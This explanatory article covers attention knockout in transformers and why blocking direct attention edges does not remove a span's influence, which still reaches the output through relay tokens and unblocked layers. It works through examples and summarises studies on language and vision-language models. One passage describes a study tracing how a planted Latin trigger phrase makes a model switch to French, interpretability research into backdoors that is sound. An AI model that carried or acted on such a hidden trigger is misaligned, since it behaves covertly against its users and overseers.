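# Why blocking attention to part of an input does not stop its influence, and how to block every route

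## What does it mean to block attention in a transformer?

Attention knockout is an experiment on transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer handles text as a series of pieces, and its attention mechanism lets each piece draw on the pieces before it. The experimenter switches off chosen attention connections, runs the model on the same text again and records how the output changes. Researchers use this to find out which parts of an input a model relies on, and at what depth in the network the information moves. The simplest version stops the last piece of the text from drawing on some earlier pieces. Those earlier pieces can still influence the output because of how a transformer passes information around.

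### What moves between positions and what stays put

A model first splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Models that also accept images turn each image into tokens and put them in the same sequence as the text. Every token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table and combines with information about the token's position in the sequence.

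The vector then goes through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with stacks of six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the vector at every position. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position, called the *final token*, into a probability for every possible next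 token. The experimenter studies this prediction.

The feed-forward part transforms the vector at one position and puts the result back at the same position. The normalisation steps also handle one vector at a time. Only attention brings in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. So if no other position can attend to a token in any layer, the token's content cannot leave its own position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this limit in tracing how a trigger phrase affects a Llama-type model. It notes that when all attention to the trigger is blocked, the feed-forward layers cannot carry it to the end of the prompt. The limit holds for standard transformers, but Mamba models, for example, pass information between positions through a running state instead.

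### How a block works

Attention does its work through heads, small units that run side by side within a layer. The original transformer had eight per layer and Llama 3.1 405B has 128. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that reads; the key and the value belong to the position that it reads. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position j, and divides it by the square root of d, the length of those vectors:

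sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values at all positions, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn very little if it could look ahead at the answer. The model therefore adds a mask M to the scores before the softmax:

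αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ + Mᵢₘ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions m. An entry of 0 in M leaves the score unchanged. An entry of −∞ makes the numerator exp(−∞) = 0, so j contributes nothing to i, however high its score was. The *causal mask*, which Vaswani and colleagues used in 2017, has −∞ wherever j comes after i.

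Attention knockout sets more entries of the same matrix to −∞, for pairs of positions that the model could normally use. The model's parameters and the input tokens stay the same. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines its blocks this way, with 0 preserving the connection from query i to key j and −∞ cutting it.

Blocking a token also increases the weight on the tokens that remain readable, because the softmax weights always sum to one. If a position gives a weight of 0.5 to one word and 0.3 and 0.2 to two others, blocking the first word raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In general, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − b), where b is the total weight the blocked tokens had. A change in the output could therefore come from losing the blocked tokens or from the larger weights on the others.

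*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant designed to avoid this. It sets the unwanted weight to zero after the softmax, which in the example leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The other tokens then contribute exactly what they did before, but the weights sum to only 0.5, so the head adds up less than in a normal run, which is also a disturbance. Both calculations are exact only in the first layer where attention is blocked. After that layer, the reading position's residual stream differs from the one in the normal run, so its queries and scores differ too.

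Edits to a model's stored context involve its *KV cache*, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The model writes text one token at a time. For each new token, it computes only that token's query, key and value, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

### Edges and their direction

An *edge* from position A to position B lets B attend to A in one attention layer, so information can flow from A to B. The *blocked span* consists of the tokens whose influence an experimenter wants to remove. A *direct edge* runs from the blocked span to the final token, and a *direct block* is a knockout that cuts only direct edges.

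In a 100-token prompt, each position can read itself and every position before it, which makes 5,050 edges per layer and 242,400 in a 48-layer model. A direct block of a three-token span, applied in every layer, cuts only 144 of them. The tokens between the span and the end of the prompt can still read the span.

Papers differ on which way to draw the arrow for an attention edge. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) and *Instruction Anchor* (2026) draw it from the position being read to the position that reads. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which introduced attention knockout, uses the opposite direction, as do He and colleagues. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also uses that direction, listing its edges from query tokens to key tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues,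 2026) uses both. In its results, "answer → question" means that the answer position reads the question, but an arrow in its appendix goes from the question towards the answer.

Confusing the two conventions reverses the direction of a block. Huynh and colleagues test a block called "distractor → text", which stops text tokens from attending to irrelevant pictures. A reader used to the other convention would think it stops the pictures from attending to the text. In a prompt with the pictures first, that block would do nothing, because the causal mask already prevents the pictures from attending to later text.

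### The study that introduced attention knockout

Geva and colleagues developed the method to study how language models recall facts. To complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation that the other words express. The team wanted to know in which layers the subject and the relation each reach the final token. They sampled similar prompts from the CounterFact dataset and kept those that each model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

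For each query, the researchers cut the direct attention edges from the subject tokens to the final token in all heads, and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did the same for the non-subject tokens. Each cut covered a *layer window*, a group of consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J), which they moved step by step through the network.

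Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. The late dependence on the subject also appears beyond these two models and beyond transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and found a similar drop in their later intermediate layers.

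In GPT-like models the first position of the prompt has a special role, and blocking the final token from attending to it substantially harms the prediction, whichever token is there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, the largest drop from blocking subject tokens was 40% instead of 60%. Neither figure exactly isolates the subject's effect, because when a prompt opens with the subject, leaving the first position readable also leaves part of the subject readable.

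Geva and colleagues also varied the width of the window from 1 to 21 layers, and wider windows gave larger drops. In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject tokens in a single layer made no noticeable difference. When attention from the final token to a word is blocked in one layer, information from that word may already have reached the final token in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues list this "information leakage" among the method's limitations. They chose windows over single layers for this reason and say that windows alleviate the leakage. Windows cannot rule it out, because attention stays open in the layers outside them.

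In another GPT-2 experiment, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to all but one token of the subject's name, to find out which one the prediction depended on. The prediction usually stayed intact when the final token could still attend to the last token of the name, but typically lost 50–100% of its probability when that token was blocked. They had expected the critical information to gather at the last token of the name, which is the only one that can attend to all the others.

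None of this contradicts their conclusions, because they asked only where information from the subject moves *directly* to the last position. A large drop shows that the final token was using its direct edges in those layers, but a small drop does not settle whether the subject matters to the prediction at all.

### A word that the final token may not read

Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the direct edges from the question to the final token in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in both pictures and text. Their prompts contained a picture, a question about it and an instruction ending in "Answer Yes or No:". With the block in place, the final token could not attend to any of the question's tokens. Over 250 yes/no items, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. The drop is modest, but guessing would score about 0.5, so the model was not far above guessing even without the block.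 We can therefore tell little from these two numbers about how much of the question still got through.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) offers a clearer case. In its experiment, the model receives a picture made up of panels and an instruction that names a shape and ends in a colon. The model must then give a letter that it finds in the picture. The answer depends on the word for the shape. When no later token can read that word, the model gives the same letter as it did without blocking in only 25.3% of cases. The figure is 99.7% when only the colon is blocked from reading the word, even though the model produces its answer from the colon.

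## How does information get around a blocked edge?

In the experiment with the panels, the colon could not attend to the word for the shape, yet the model almost always gave the same letter. Other tokens had attended to the word, and the colon could attend to those tokens. Information can also get past a block that covers only some of the layers. Many experiments leave both routes open, so it helps to look at each separately first.

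### Leaks through other positions

Suppose an experimenter blocks the final token of the prompt "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" from reading "Einstein" in every layer. The word "name" comes after "Einstein" and can still read it. If it does so in layer 5, an attention head adds information about Einstein to the residual stream at "name". From layer 6 on, the model computes the key and value of "name" from that stream, and the final token can read them. Here "name" is a *relay token*, a position between the span and the final token that reads the span and that the final token reads in a later layer. A path through one or more relay tokens is an *indirect route*.

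An indirect route takes at least two layers, because every position computes its query, key and value from the streams as they were at the start of the layer, before attention adds its results. In layer 5, for example, the final token reads "name" as it was after layer 4, without the information "name" gets from "Einstein" in layer 5. A direct block would therefore cut the final token off from the span completely in a transformer with only one attention layer. Even in a deeper transformer, a relay that first reads the span in the last layer can't pass that information to the final token.

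This is strictly true only of blocks that act before the softmax. He and colleagues instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, which lets some information about the blocked word through even within one layer. In the earlier example, the two readable words kept weights of 0.3 and 0.2 because the blocked word's weight was 0.5 before it was set to zero. If that weight had been only 0.2, they would have kept 0.48 and 0.32. The blocked word's value no longer reaches the reading position, but the strength of its match with the query still affects the sum there.

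A relay can change where later heads attend, as well as pass on a copy of the information. Following the framework of Elhage and colleagues, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes three ways a later head can use what an earlier head wrote. If the earlier head's output enters the later head's values, the two heads together move information from the span to the final token, like a single "virtual attention head". If it enters the keys, it changes how strongly later tokens attend to the relay. If it enters the queries, it changes where the reading position attends.

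He and colleagues found a case of such steering in Qwen3-8B. They reversed the direct block, so that the position that produces the answer could read the name in the prompt but the other tokens could not. Almost half the time, the model then named the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none at all, and the answer position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its normal level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The other tokens had been directing the answer position's attention to the name. Where relays work like this, the direct edge and the indirect route depend on each other, so it makes little sense to credit each with a separate share of the output.

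An experimenter can look for relays by comparing a direct block with a broader one. Huynh and colleagues do this by hiding irrelevant pictures from the last prompt position alone, and then from all the text that follows the pictures.

### Leaks through other layers

The other leak does not involve relays, and Geva and colleagues chose layer windows to limit it. If an experimenter cuts the direct edges only in layers 10 to 18 of a 36-layer model, whatever the final token copied from the span in layers 1 to 9 stays in its residual stream, and the final token can attend to the span again from layer 19 on.

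*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* shows the first half of this leak in a 32-layer model with a planted trigger. Nine tokens of Latin at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French. When the researchers masked the trigger only in the late layers, the model still switched to French. As they extended the mask backwards layer by layer, the French signal weakened gradually until the mask reached layer 17. The later layers did not have to attend to the trigger because attention had already written its information into the residual stream. A mask that started at the first layer prevented the switch, no matter how many more layers it covered. Access to the trigger in later layers apparently could not replace what the first layer does with it, so an open layer does not necessarily leak.

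*VLA-Trace* uses layer windows for the same reason as Geva and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studies a small model trained for multi-step reasoning and blocks the last two layers together "to avoid information leakage across positions".

The relays need very few open layers. In the two templates where He and colleagues saw the most failures, they let the other tokens attend to the name again in just two neighbouring layers out of 36. This substantially raised the rate of exact copying, and layers 5 and 6 worked best overall. A window that covers most of a network can therefore leave the indirect routes working.

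### Three positions and two layers

A small calculation shows both leaks. Three positions, the span, the relay and the final position, are in a row, and each holds a single number in place of a residual stream. The span starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, so any value above 0 that later appears in those two comes from the span. In each of two layers, every position takes the mean of all the positions it may read, including itself, and adds that mean to its own number. Under the usual causal mask, the span reads only itself, the relay reads the span and itself, and the final position reads all three.

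| | Span | Relay | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **No block** | | | |
| after layer 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 0 + (1 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| after layer 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.5 + (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 | 0.33 + (2 + 0.5 + 0.33)/3 ≈ 1.28 |
| **Direct block in both layers** | | | |
| after layer 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 + (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| after layer 2 | 4 | 1.75 | 0 + (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 |
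| **Relay cannot read the span either** | | | |
| after layer 1 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| after layer 2 | 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

Without a block, the final position ends at about 1.28. If only the direct edge from the span is blocked, the final position is still at 0 after the first layer, because the relay held nothing from the span when that layer began. By the second layer the relay holds 0.5, and half of that reaches the final position. Blocking the edge from the span to the relay as well brings the result down to 0.

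The influence left after a block can differ from the influence that took the indirect route in the normal run. Here 0.25 is left, but in the normal run the relay contributed only 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17, because the final position gave it a weight of one third. The other 1.11 came through direct reads. The block removes the span from the mean, which raises the relay's weight to one half. If the experimenter instead sets the span's weight to zero after the averaging, the same 0.17 is left.

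Information still leaks through the layers if both of the span's outgoing edges are cut in only one of the two. If the cut is in layer 2, the final position already holds 0.33 and the relay 0.5. The final position adds the mean of these two numbers and ends at 0.75. If the cut is in layer 1, the final position and the relay are both still at 0 when layer 2 begins. The final position then reads the span, which has grown to 2, and ends at 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Either way, more than half of the original 1.28 remains.

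### Which positions can reach which?

A real prompt has too many routes to trace by hand, but we can track them with a table of zeros and ones. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if information at position i can reach position j within one layer, and 0 otherwise. The row is the source and the column is the reader, which matches the direction of the edges so far but reverses the order in the mask M. Every diagonal entry is 1 because the residual stream carries each position's content into the next layer whatever attention does.

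*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) models a stack of such layers by multiplying A by itself under Boolean rules, in which 1 + 1 = 1. The entry for i and j in A × A is 1 if i reaches some position k in the first layer and k reaches j in the second. Similarly, the L-th power of A shows which inputs can reach which outputs through L layers, a property called *reachability*. Li and Guo begin with the convention given here but reverse it when they define which position can "query" which. In that definition, an entry in row i and column j means that information flows from j to i.

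In the three-position example with a direct block, the rows of A are 1, 1, 0 for the span, 0, 1, 1 for the relay and 0, 0, 1 for the final position. The 0 at the end of the span's row is the blocked edge. In A × A the span's row is 1, 1, 1, because information can move from the span to the relay in the first layer and from the relay to the final position in the second. If attention from the relay to the span is also blocked, the span's row is 1, 0, 0 in A and in every power of A.

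Li and Guo prove that once an entry in these powers becomes 1, it never goes back to 0. If i can reach j in L layers, it can also do so in L + 1, because the content can stay at j for the last layer. They also prove that the powers eventually stop changing. A table for n positions has only n² entries, so it cannot keep gaining 1s forever, and once a further layer adds none, no later layer can add any. Li and Guo use the final table to design masks for training.

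How soon it settles depends on the mask. The ordinary causal mask settles after one layer, since each position already reads everything before it. A direct block takes two layers if there is at least one relay. Sliding-window attention, in which each token reads only itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it, takes many more. With 101 tokens and a window of five, information from the first token moves at most four places per layer and needs 25 layers to reach the last. Models with such windows rely on relays for everything further back than the window. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, use *radius* for the number of layers that information from the first token needs to reach the furthest one. They studied attention without residual connections, where the vectors at different positions become more and more alike with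 depth. Their proof guarantees a slower rate of convergence when the mask's radius is larger.

Li and Guo assume the same mask in every layer. For a knockout in a window of layers, we can multiply the layers' different tables in order instead of taking a power of one table. The product also shows the leak through layers. In the example where both edges are cut only in layer 2, the span's content reaches the final position in layer 1, and that position's diagonal entry carries it through layer 2.

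A 0 in the final table guarantees that the span's content cannot affect the output at that position. A 1 means only that a route exists, and very little information may pass through it.

### Why the number of paths is not a measure of influence

Suppose that there is one span token, followed by r relays that cannot read each other, and then the final token, in a network of L layers. On a direct path, the content waits at the span, crosses to the final token in one of the layers and stays there. There are L layers to choose from, so there are L direct paths. An indirect path needs two crossings, to a relay in one layer and to the final token in a later one. There are L(L − 1)/2 ways to choose two layers in order, and r relays to go through:

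direct paths = L  indirect paths = r · L(L − 1)/2

With 36 layers and ten relays, there are 36 direct paths and 6,300 indirect ones. In an ordinary prompt, the relays can also attend to each other, so content may pass through several in turn. This raises the total for the same twelve tokens to about 13.3 billion paths, and a direct block in every layer removes 36 of them.

The block can still be useful, because paths carry very different amounts. Each crossing multiplies the content by an attention weight, so a path with two crossings multiplies it twice. Suppose the final token gives the span a weight of 0.1 in every layer, each relay gives the span 0.01, and the final token gives each relay 0.01. A direct path then carries 0.1 and an indirect one 0.0001. Together, the direct paths carry 3.6, while all 6,300 indirect paths carry only 0.63. If both weights on the indirect paths were also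 0.1, the same 6,300 paths would carry 63.

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, give a weighted version of the reachability table. They call all the indirect paths between two tokens their *runway*, and ask how much a small change at the earlier token can change the later one. Their answer for L layers is an upper bound:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × [(I + W⁽ᴸ⁾) … (I + W⁽²⁾)(I + W⁽¹⁾)]

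W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the attention weights of layer l, and I represents the residual stream, which passes each position's content on unchanged. The constant C allows for amplification by the learned matrices and the feed-forward parts. The bound uses the entry of the product that links the two tokens. This entry is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. For the three-position example, C is 1 and the bound is exact, at 1.28. In a trained model, the bound is only an upper limit, because contributions from different paths are vectors that can cancel, and a relay may pass on features of the span that don't affect the answer.

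Lee and Clark also point out that the final token can attend to a relay more or less strongly, but it cannot take the relay's own content without also taking what the relay absorbed from the span.

### How influence spreads with depth

Path counts settle little, so the next step is to add up the weights. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks made of attention alone. Wu and colleagues note that from the second layer on, tokens attend to representations that earlier layers have already mixed. The softmax gives every permitted edge a weight above zero, so only a mask can close a route completely. As a result, the early tokens, which can reach the most positions, gain influence with every layer. Under the causal mask, the first token's share of the influence on every position tends to 1 as the network gets deeper.

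Wu and colleagues also consider attention that fades with distance. The influence of a token x places back is then proportional to the number of paths from it times e⁻ᵐˣ, where m sets how fast attention fades. More distant tokens have more paths, but each path carries less, so influence peaks at about x = t/(eᵐ − 1), where t is one less than the number of layers. If attention halves with each step back, the peak is at x = t. In a 36-layer network of this kind, the most influential token would be about 35 places back, even though the nearest tokens get the most attention in each layer. An attention pattern from one layer can therefore be a poor guide to where the final token's information comes from.

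Trained models don't collapse onto the first token in this way, and Wu and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem. Two later papers explain it by the residual stream, which lets each position keep its own content. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses nearly the same model as the three-position example, with equal attention to all readable positions plus a residual connection. This is a fair description of an untrained network, whose random queries and keys produce no systematic preferences. The three-position example shows the resulting pattern, in which the middle position has the least influence on the final one. If one position starts at 1 and the other two at 0, the final position ends at 1.28 when the 1 starts in the first position, 0.94 when it starts in the middle and 1.78 when it starts in the last. Content from the first position arrives by many routes, and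 the residual stream preserves content already in the last. Content from the middle has fewer routes than content from the first position, and attention dilutes it on the way.

Chowdhury derived an exact formula for this U-shaped curve at any depth and compared it with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and measured influence ranked the positions in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99). The U-shape remained after training, but with sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from unrelated documents, the peaks fell on the boundaries between them, so training had given some positions far more influence than the mask alone would.

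In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) studied ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they estimated how much attention adds relative to what the residual stream already holds. From this they calculated how much each input token should influence the final position, and they compared the result with the measured effect of small changes to each token on the model's prediction. They defined the error as the average distance influence would have to move along the text to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. This distance was 62% of the text's length when the calculation left out the residual stream, 60% with a fixed half-and-half mix of attention and residual stream, and 9% with the estimated mix.

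In their model, each additional layer moves influence towards earlier tokens, while a stronger residual stream keeps it near the end. A span near the start of a prompt also has the most later tokens that can act as relays, so it is probably the hardest to isolate with a direct block. But these curves add up every path from a token, direct and indirect, so they don't show how much influence would remain without the direct edges. Measuring that requires cutting those edges in a trained model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports doing this in Qwen3-VL-4B, where blocking the last token's attention to the picture in every layer had almost no effect on accuracy.

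## How much influence survives, and which tokens carry it?

Most of the studies below compare a direct block with a broader one in models that take both pictures and text. A picture occupies consecutive tokens, and the text after it is often a single question, so there are few relays to consider.

### Irrelevant pictures reach the answer through the question

Huynh and colleagues studied how irrelevant pictures lead a model to wrong answers. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about one picture. They showed the model that picture and up to five distractors in random order, followed by the question. They asked each question several times, moving the correct option through every position, and counted it as answered correctly only if the model chose that option every time.

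With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 2,323 questions that it had answered correctly from the relevant picture alone, and still answered 4,118 correctly. The distractors lowered its accuracy, averaged over the option orders, by 13.1 percentage points. Naming the relevant picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, so picking the wrong picture was a minor cause of the failures.

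The researchers then blocked attention to the distractors from three increasingly large groups of tokens: the final token alone; all the text after the last picture, including the final token; and everything outside the distractors, which adds the relevant picture and the markers between pictures. The table shows the percentage of the 2,323 failed questions that each intervention corrected when applied to different groups of the model's 28 layers.

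| Distractors hidden from | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the final token | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| all text after the pictures | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| every position outside the distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |

The direct block repairs almost nothing. A block in layers 9 to 17 leaves 19 other layers where the final token could pick up the distractors, but the repair is still only 3% when the block covers the whole network. The distractors can therefore do nearly all of their harm without the direct edges.

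The text block leaves a route open when the relevant picture comes after a distractor, because the picture's tokens can attend to the distractor and pass information from it to the question. Blocking this route too, in all layers, raises the repairs from 57% to 76%. This route seems to matter most early in the network, where the text block repairs 19% and the broadest block repairs 34%.

When the broadest block covers all layers, no information from the distractors can leave their positions, yet 24% of the failed questions stay wrong. Some of these errors probably occur because the distractors still make the prompt longer. Huynh and colleagues also tested plain black pictures of the same size, which lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 points on average, nearly a fifth of the drop caused by the real distractors.

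None of these blocks tests the relays alone, which would require hiding the distractors from the question while leaving the final token's direct edges open. Without that test, we cannot attribute the whole 44-point gap between 3% and 47% to the relays, because more information might flow through the final token's direct edges once the question no longer supplies it.

The text block was at least selective. In layers 9 to 17, it spoiled only 5% of previously correct answers, the same share as the broadest block. The broadest block also fixed 92% of the wrong answers that the text block fixed, so the two seem to act on the same fault.

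Huynh and colleagues compared these blocks with a mask that other researchers had proposed for prompts with several pictures, which stops each picture from attending to anything before it. In layers 9 to 17, this mask repaired only 10% of the failed questions and spoiled 57% of the correct answers. If the question is the main relay, that would explain the low repair rate, because the mask still lets the question attend to every distractor. The mask may spoil correct answers because it also cuts the relevant picture off from the start of the prompt, including the first position, which tends to attract a lot of attention whatever it contains. The 10% repair rate is an average across datasets, with rates ranging from 4% on CLEVR, which uses computer-generated scenes, to 53% on BLINK, where only 89 questions had failed.

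The attention weights are consistent with this account. The final token gives the pictures at most 13% of its attention in any layer, but its attention to the question peaks at 46% in layer 14, inside the window where the text block works best. The question's tokens give the pictures about 10–15% of their attention. With five distractors in the prompt, only 23–39% of that attention goes to the relevant picture.

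Training can change what the question's tokens pick up. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give the same answers with distractors as without them, which raised its score with five distractors from 51.4% to 67.0%. Attention from the question's tokens shifted from the distractors to the relevant picture, mostly in layers 9 to 17, even though the training objective did not directly target attention. The same shift appeared after ordinary fine-tuning on prompts with distractors, so it does not depend on that objective.

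### The gist gets through, but many details do not

A long description reveals more than a one-letter answer about what kind of information the relays carry. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, gave the model InternVL2-76B 80 random photographs of everyday scenes and the instruction "describe the image". They blocked the reply's tokens from attending to the photograph in every layer. Each new word could then draw only on the instruction and the words before it. The instruction was the same for every photograph, so anything specific in the reply had to come from what the instruction's tokens had picked up by attending to the photograph.

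A language model listed the objects in the descriptions with and without the block, then compared the two lists. The resulting F1 score combines the share of original objects that remain in the new description with the share of objects in the new description that were in the original. It runs from 0 to 1, but even harmless blocks scored only about 0.8 because the model was not always consistent about which objects counted as the same.

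The direct block scored 0.4. In one example, the model still described a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap, the toothpaste and the mouthwash. In another, it described a marine's white cap as black. The score counts only objects, so it misses some errors. For a photograph of a pigeon standing on a bagel, the model with the block in place described a pigeon defecating from a ledge, and the judge found no invented objects.

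Kaduri and colleagues also reversed the block, so that the reply could attend to the photograph but the instruction could not. The score fell to 0, but the replies were refusals, consisting of repeated apologies or statements that the model had no access to visual content. The score therefore doesn't prove that all information from the photograph passes through the instruction.

A likely explanation is that the model produces the first word of its reply at the last position of the prompt, which could attend to the photograph under the direct block but not under the reversed block. Once the reply had begun with an apology, the later words probably just continued it, even though they could attend to the photograph. The zero shows that the instruction's tokens must attend to the photograph before the model can begin a description. It does not measure how much influence the direct edges could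 carry.

The researchers then varied the layer at which each block began, keeping it in place from there to the top. Blocks that began at layer 40 or later hardly changed the descriptions. The score rose steeply as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40, whichever tokens the block affected. In a further test, they allowed attention to the photograph only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. The scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, even when this restriction applied to both the instruction and the reply. Like the nine layers in the study with distractors, layers 20 to 40 are in the middle part of the network.

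When the model gives details that a direct block would remove, it seems to draw on the photograph itself. Kaduri and colleagues took 231 objects, from 68 photographs, that had disappeared from the reply under the block, and checked where the model attended when it named them in the normal run. In the best group of layers, attention peaked on the object or right next to it in almost 73% of cases.

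Another of their tests shows how little detail the instruction's tokens hold. After the model had read a photograph with the instruction to describe it, the researchers kept only the instruction's tokens and asked new yes/no questions. Accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 85% with the full photograph and about 50% for guessing. It stayed fairly high on the type of scene (73.5%, against 83.5% with the photograph), but fell from 98% to 57% on whether an object was present and from 87% to 47% on colours. Adding back the 5% of picture tokens that had received the most attention raised the average to 81%.

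How much influence survives a direct block therefore depends on what the experimenter measures. If the experimenter had asked only whether a photograph shows a cat, the block might have seemed to have no effect.

### A small drop can be most of what there was to lose

The starting accuracy also matters. In the yes/no experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues, directly blocking attention to the question lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. They attribute the remaining influence to relays such as the punctuation and the words "Answer Yes or No:", which pick up the question's content in the early layers.

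However, the 0.056 drop in accuracy was almost two thirds of the model's original margin over guessing, which was only 0.088. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.020 to 0.096, so the direct edges could account for anywhere from less than a quarter to all of what the model gained from the prompt.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the direct edges matter when the question comes after the picture. Blocking the final token's attention to a random stretch of text of the same length changed accuracy by only 0.008. Blocking its attention to the picture had no effect, which matches the other findings about pictures.

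When the question came before the picture, the pattern reversed. Blocking the final token from attending to the question had no measurable effect, while blocking it from attending to the picture lowered accuracy by 0.096, from 0.576 to 0.480, which is about chance. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer then depends on the picture instead of the question. But the picture's tokens may also carry information from the question. They come after the question in this order, so they can attend to it, and the researchers' measurements show that the vectors at those positions change when a question comes first. Blocking attention to the picture's tokens would then remove information about both the picture and the question.

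A broader block that also covered the relays would help decide between these readings. Abhinandan and colleagues ran one and report that it behaved "less cleanly". When the question came first, hiding the picture this way lowered accuracy by 0.204, to about 0.37. Guessing without the picture should still get half the answers right, so the block must have disturbed something else too.

### From a word to a place in the picture

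*How VLMs Plan What's Next* gives the clearest account of a relay, using a panel task on which the same model makes almost no mistakes. Each picture is a strip of four panels, and each panel shows a letter inside a shape. The prompt asks a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" and ends with "Answer:". Seven tokens lie between the word for the shape and the final colon, including the question mark, the word "Answer" and a few formatting tokens.

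The researchers used activation patching to find out what each token holds. They ran the model on two prompts and copied one internal vector from the first run into the second, using pictures chosen so that different kinds of information would produce different letters. Suppose the first prompt asks about a star in panel 3 and the second asks about a heart in panel 1. If the copied vector holds the first run's answer, the model gives the letter inside the star in the second run. If the vector holds only the star's location, the model gives the letter in panel 3 of the second picture.

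The model's representation of the word for the shape comes to include a location. When the researchers copied the outputs of 16 attention heads at that word, in layers 15 to 21, from one run into a second, the model answered from the first run's panel in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. The heads combine queries that specify which shape to look for with keys from the picture's tokens that indicate where each shape is. Their output points to a panel but does not include the letter, which the model reads later.

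The pointer then has to reach the colon. The researchers found 16 heads at the colon, mostly in layers 19 to 23, that fetch it, and called them *relay heads*. These heads are part of the final token's own attention and are not relay tokens. When the relay heads received the first run's values from the word for the shape and everything after it, the pointer moved in 87.5% of cases. It moved in 47.3% when those values came from the word for the shape alone, and in 9.9% when they came from the question mark alone. No other single token exceeded 0.2%. The heads read the pointer mainly from the word for the shape, where it was formed, and partly from later tokens, none of which holds much of it.

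Blocking the relay heads from all the text before the colon left only 7.8% of the answers unchanged, compared with 99.8% for the same number of random heads from the same layers. A model that had lost only the pointer could still guess among the four letters and match its original answer a quarter of the time. Since 7.8% is well below that, the block probably removed more than the pointer. For example, the heads also lost access to the instruction.

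At layers 23 to 29, copying the colon's vector transfers the pointer, and from layer 30 on it transfers the letter. Between these two stages, another group of 32 heads at the colon follows the pointer back to the picture and reads the letter there. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* calls these *gaze heads*.

### When either route is enough

The relay heads are essential, but the colon does not need to attend directly to the word for the shape. If that direct edge is blocked, the answers survive because the relay heads can collect the pointer from the tokens in between. Blocking only those tokens from attending to the word leaves 90.6% of the answers unchanged. Blocking both routes leaves 25.3% unchanged, which is what a random choice among four letters would give.

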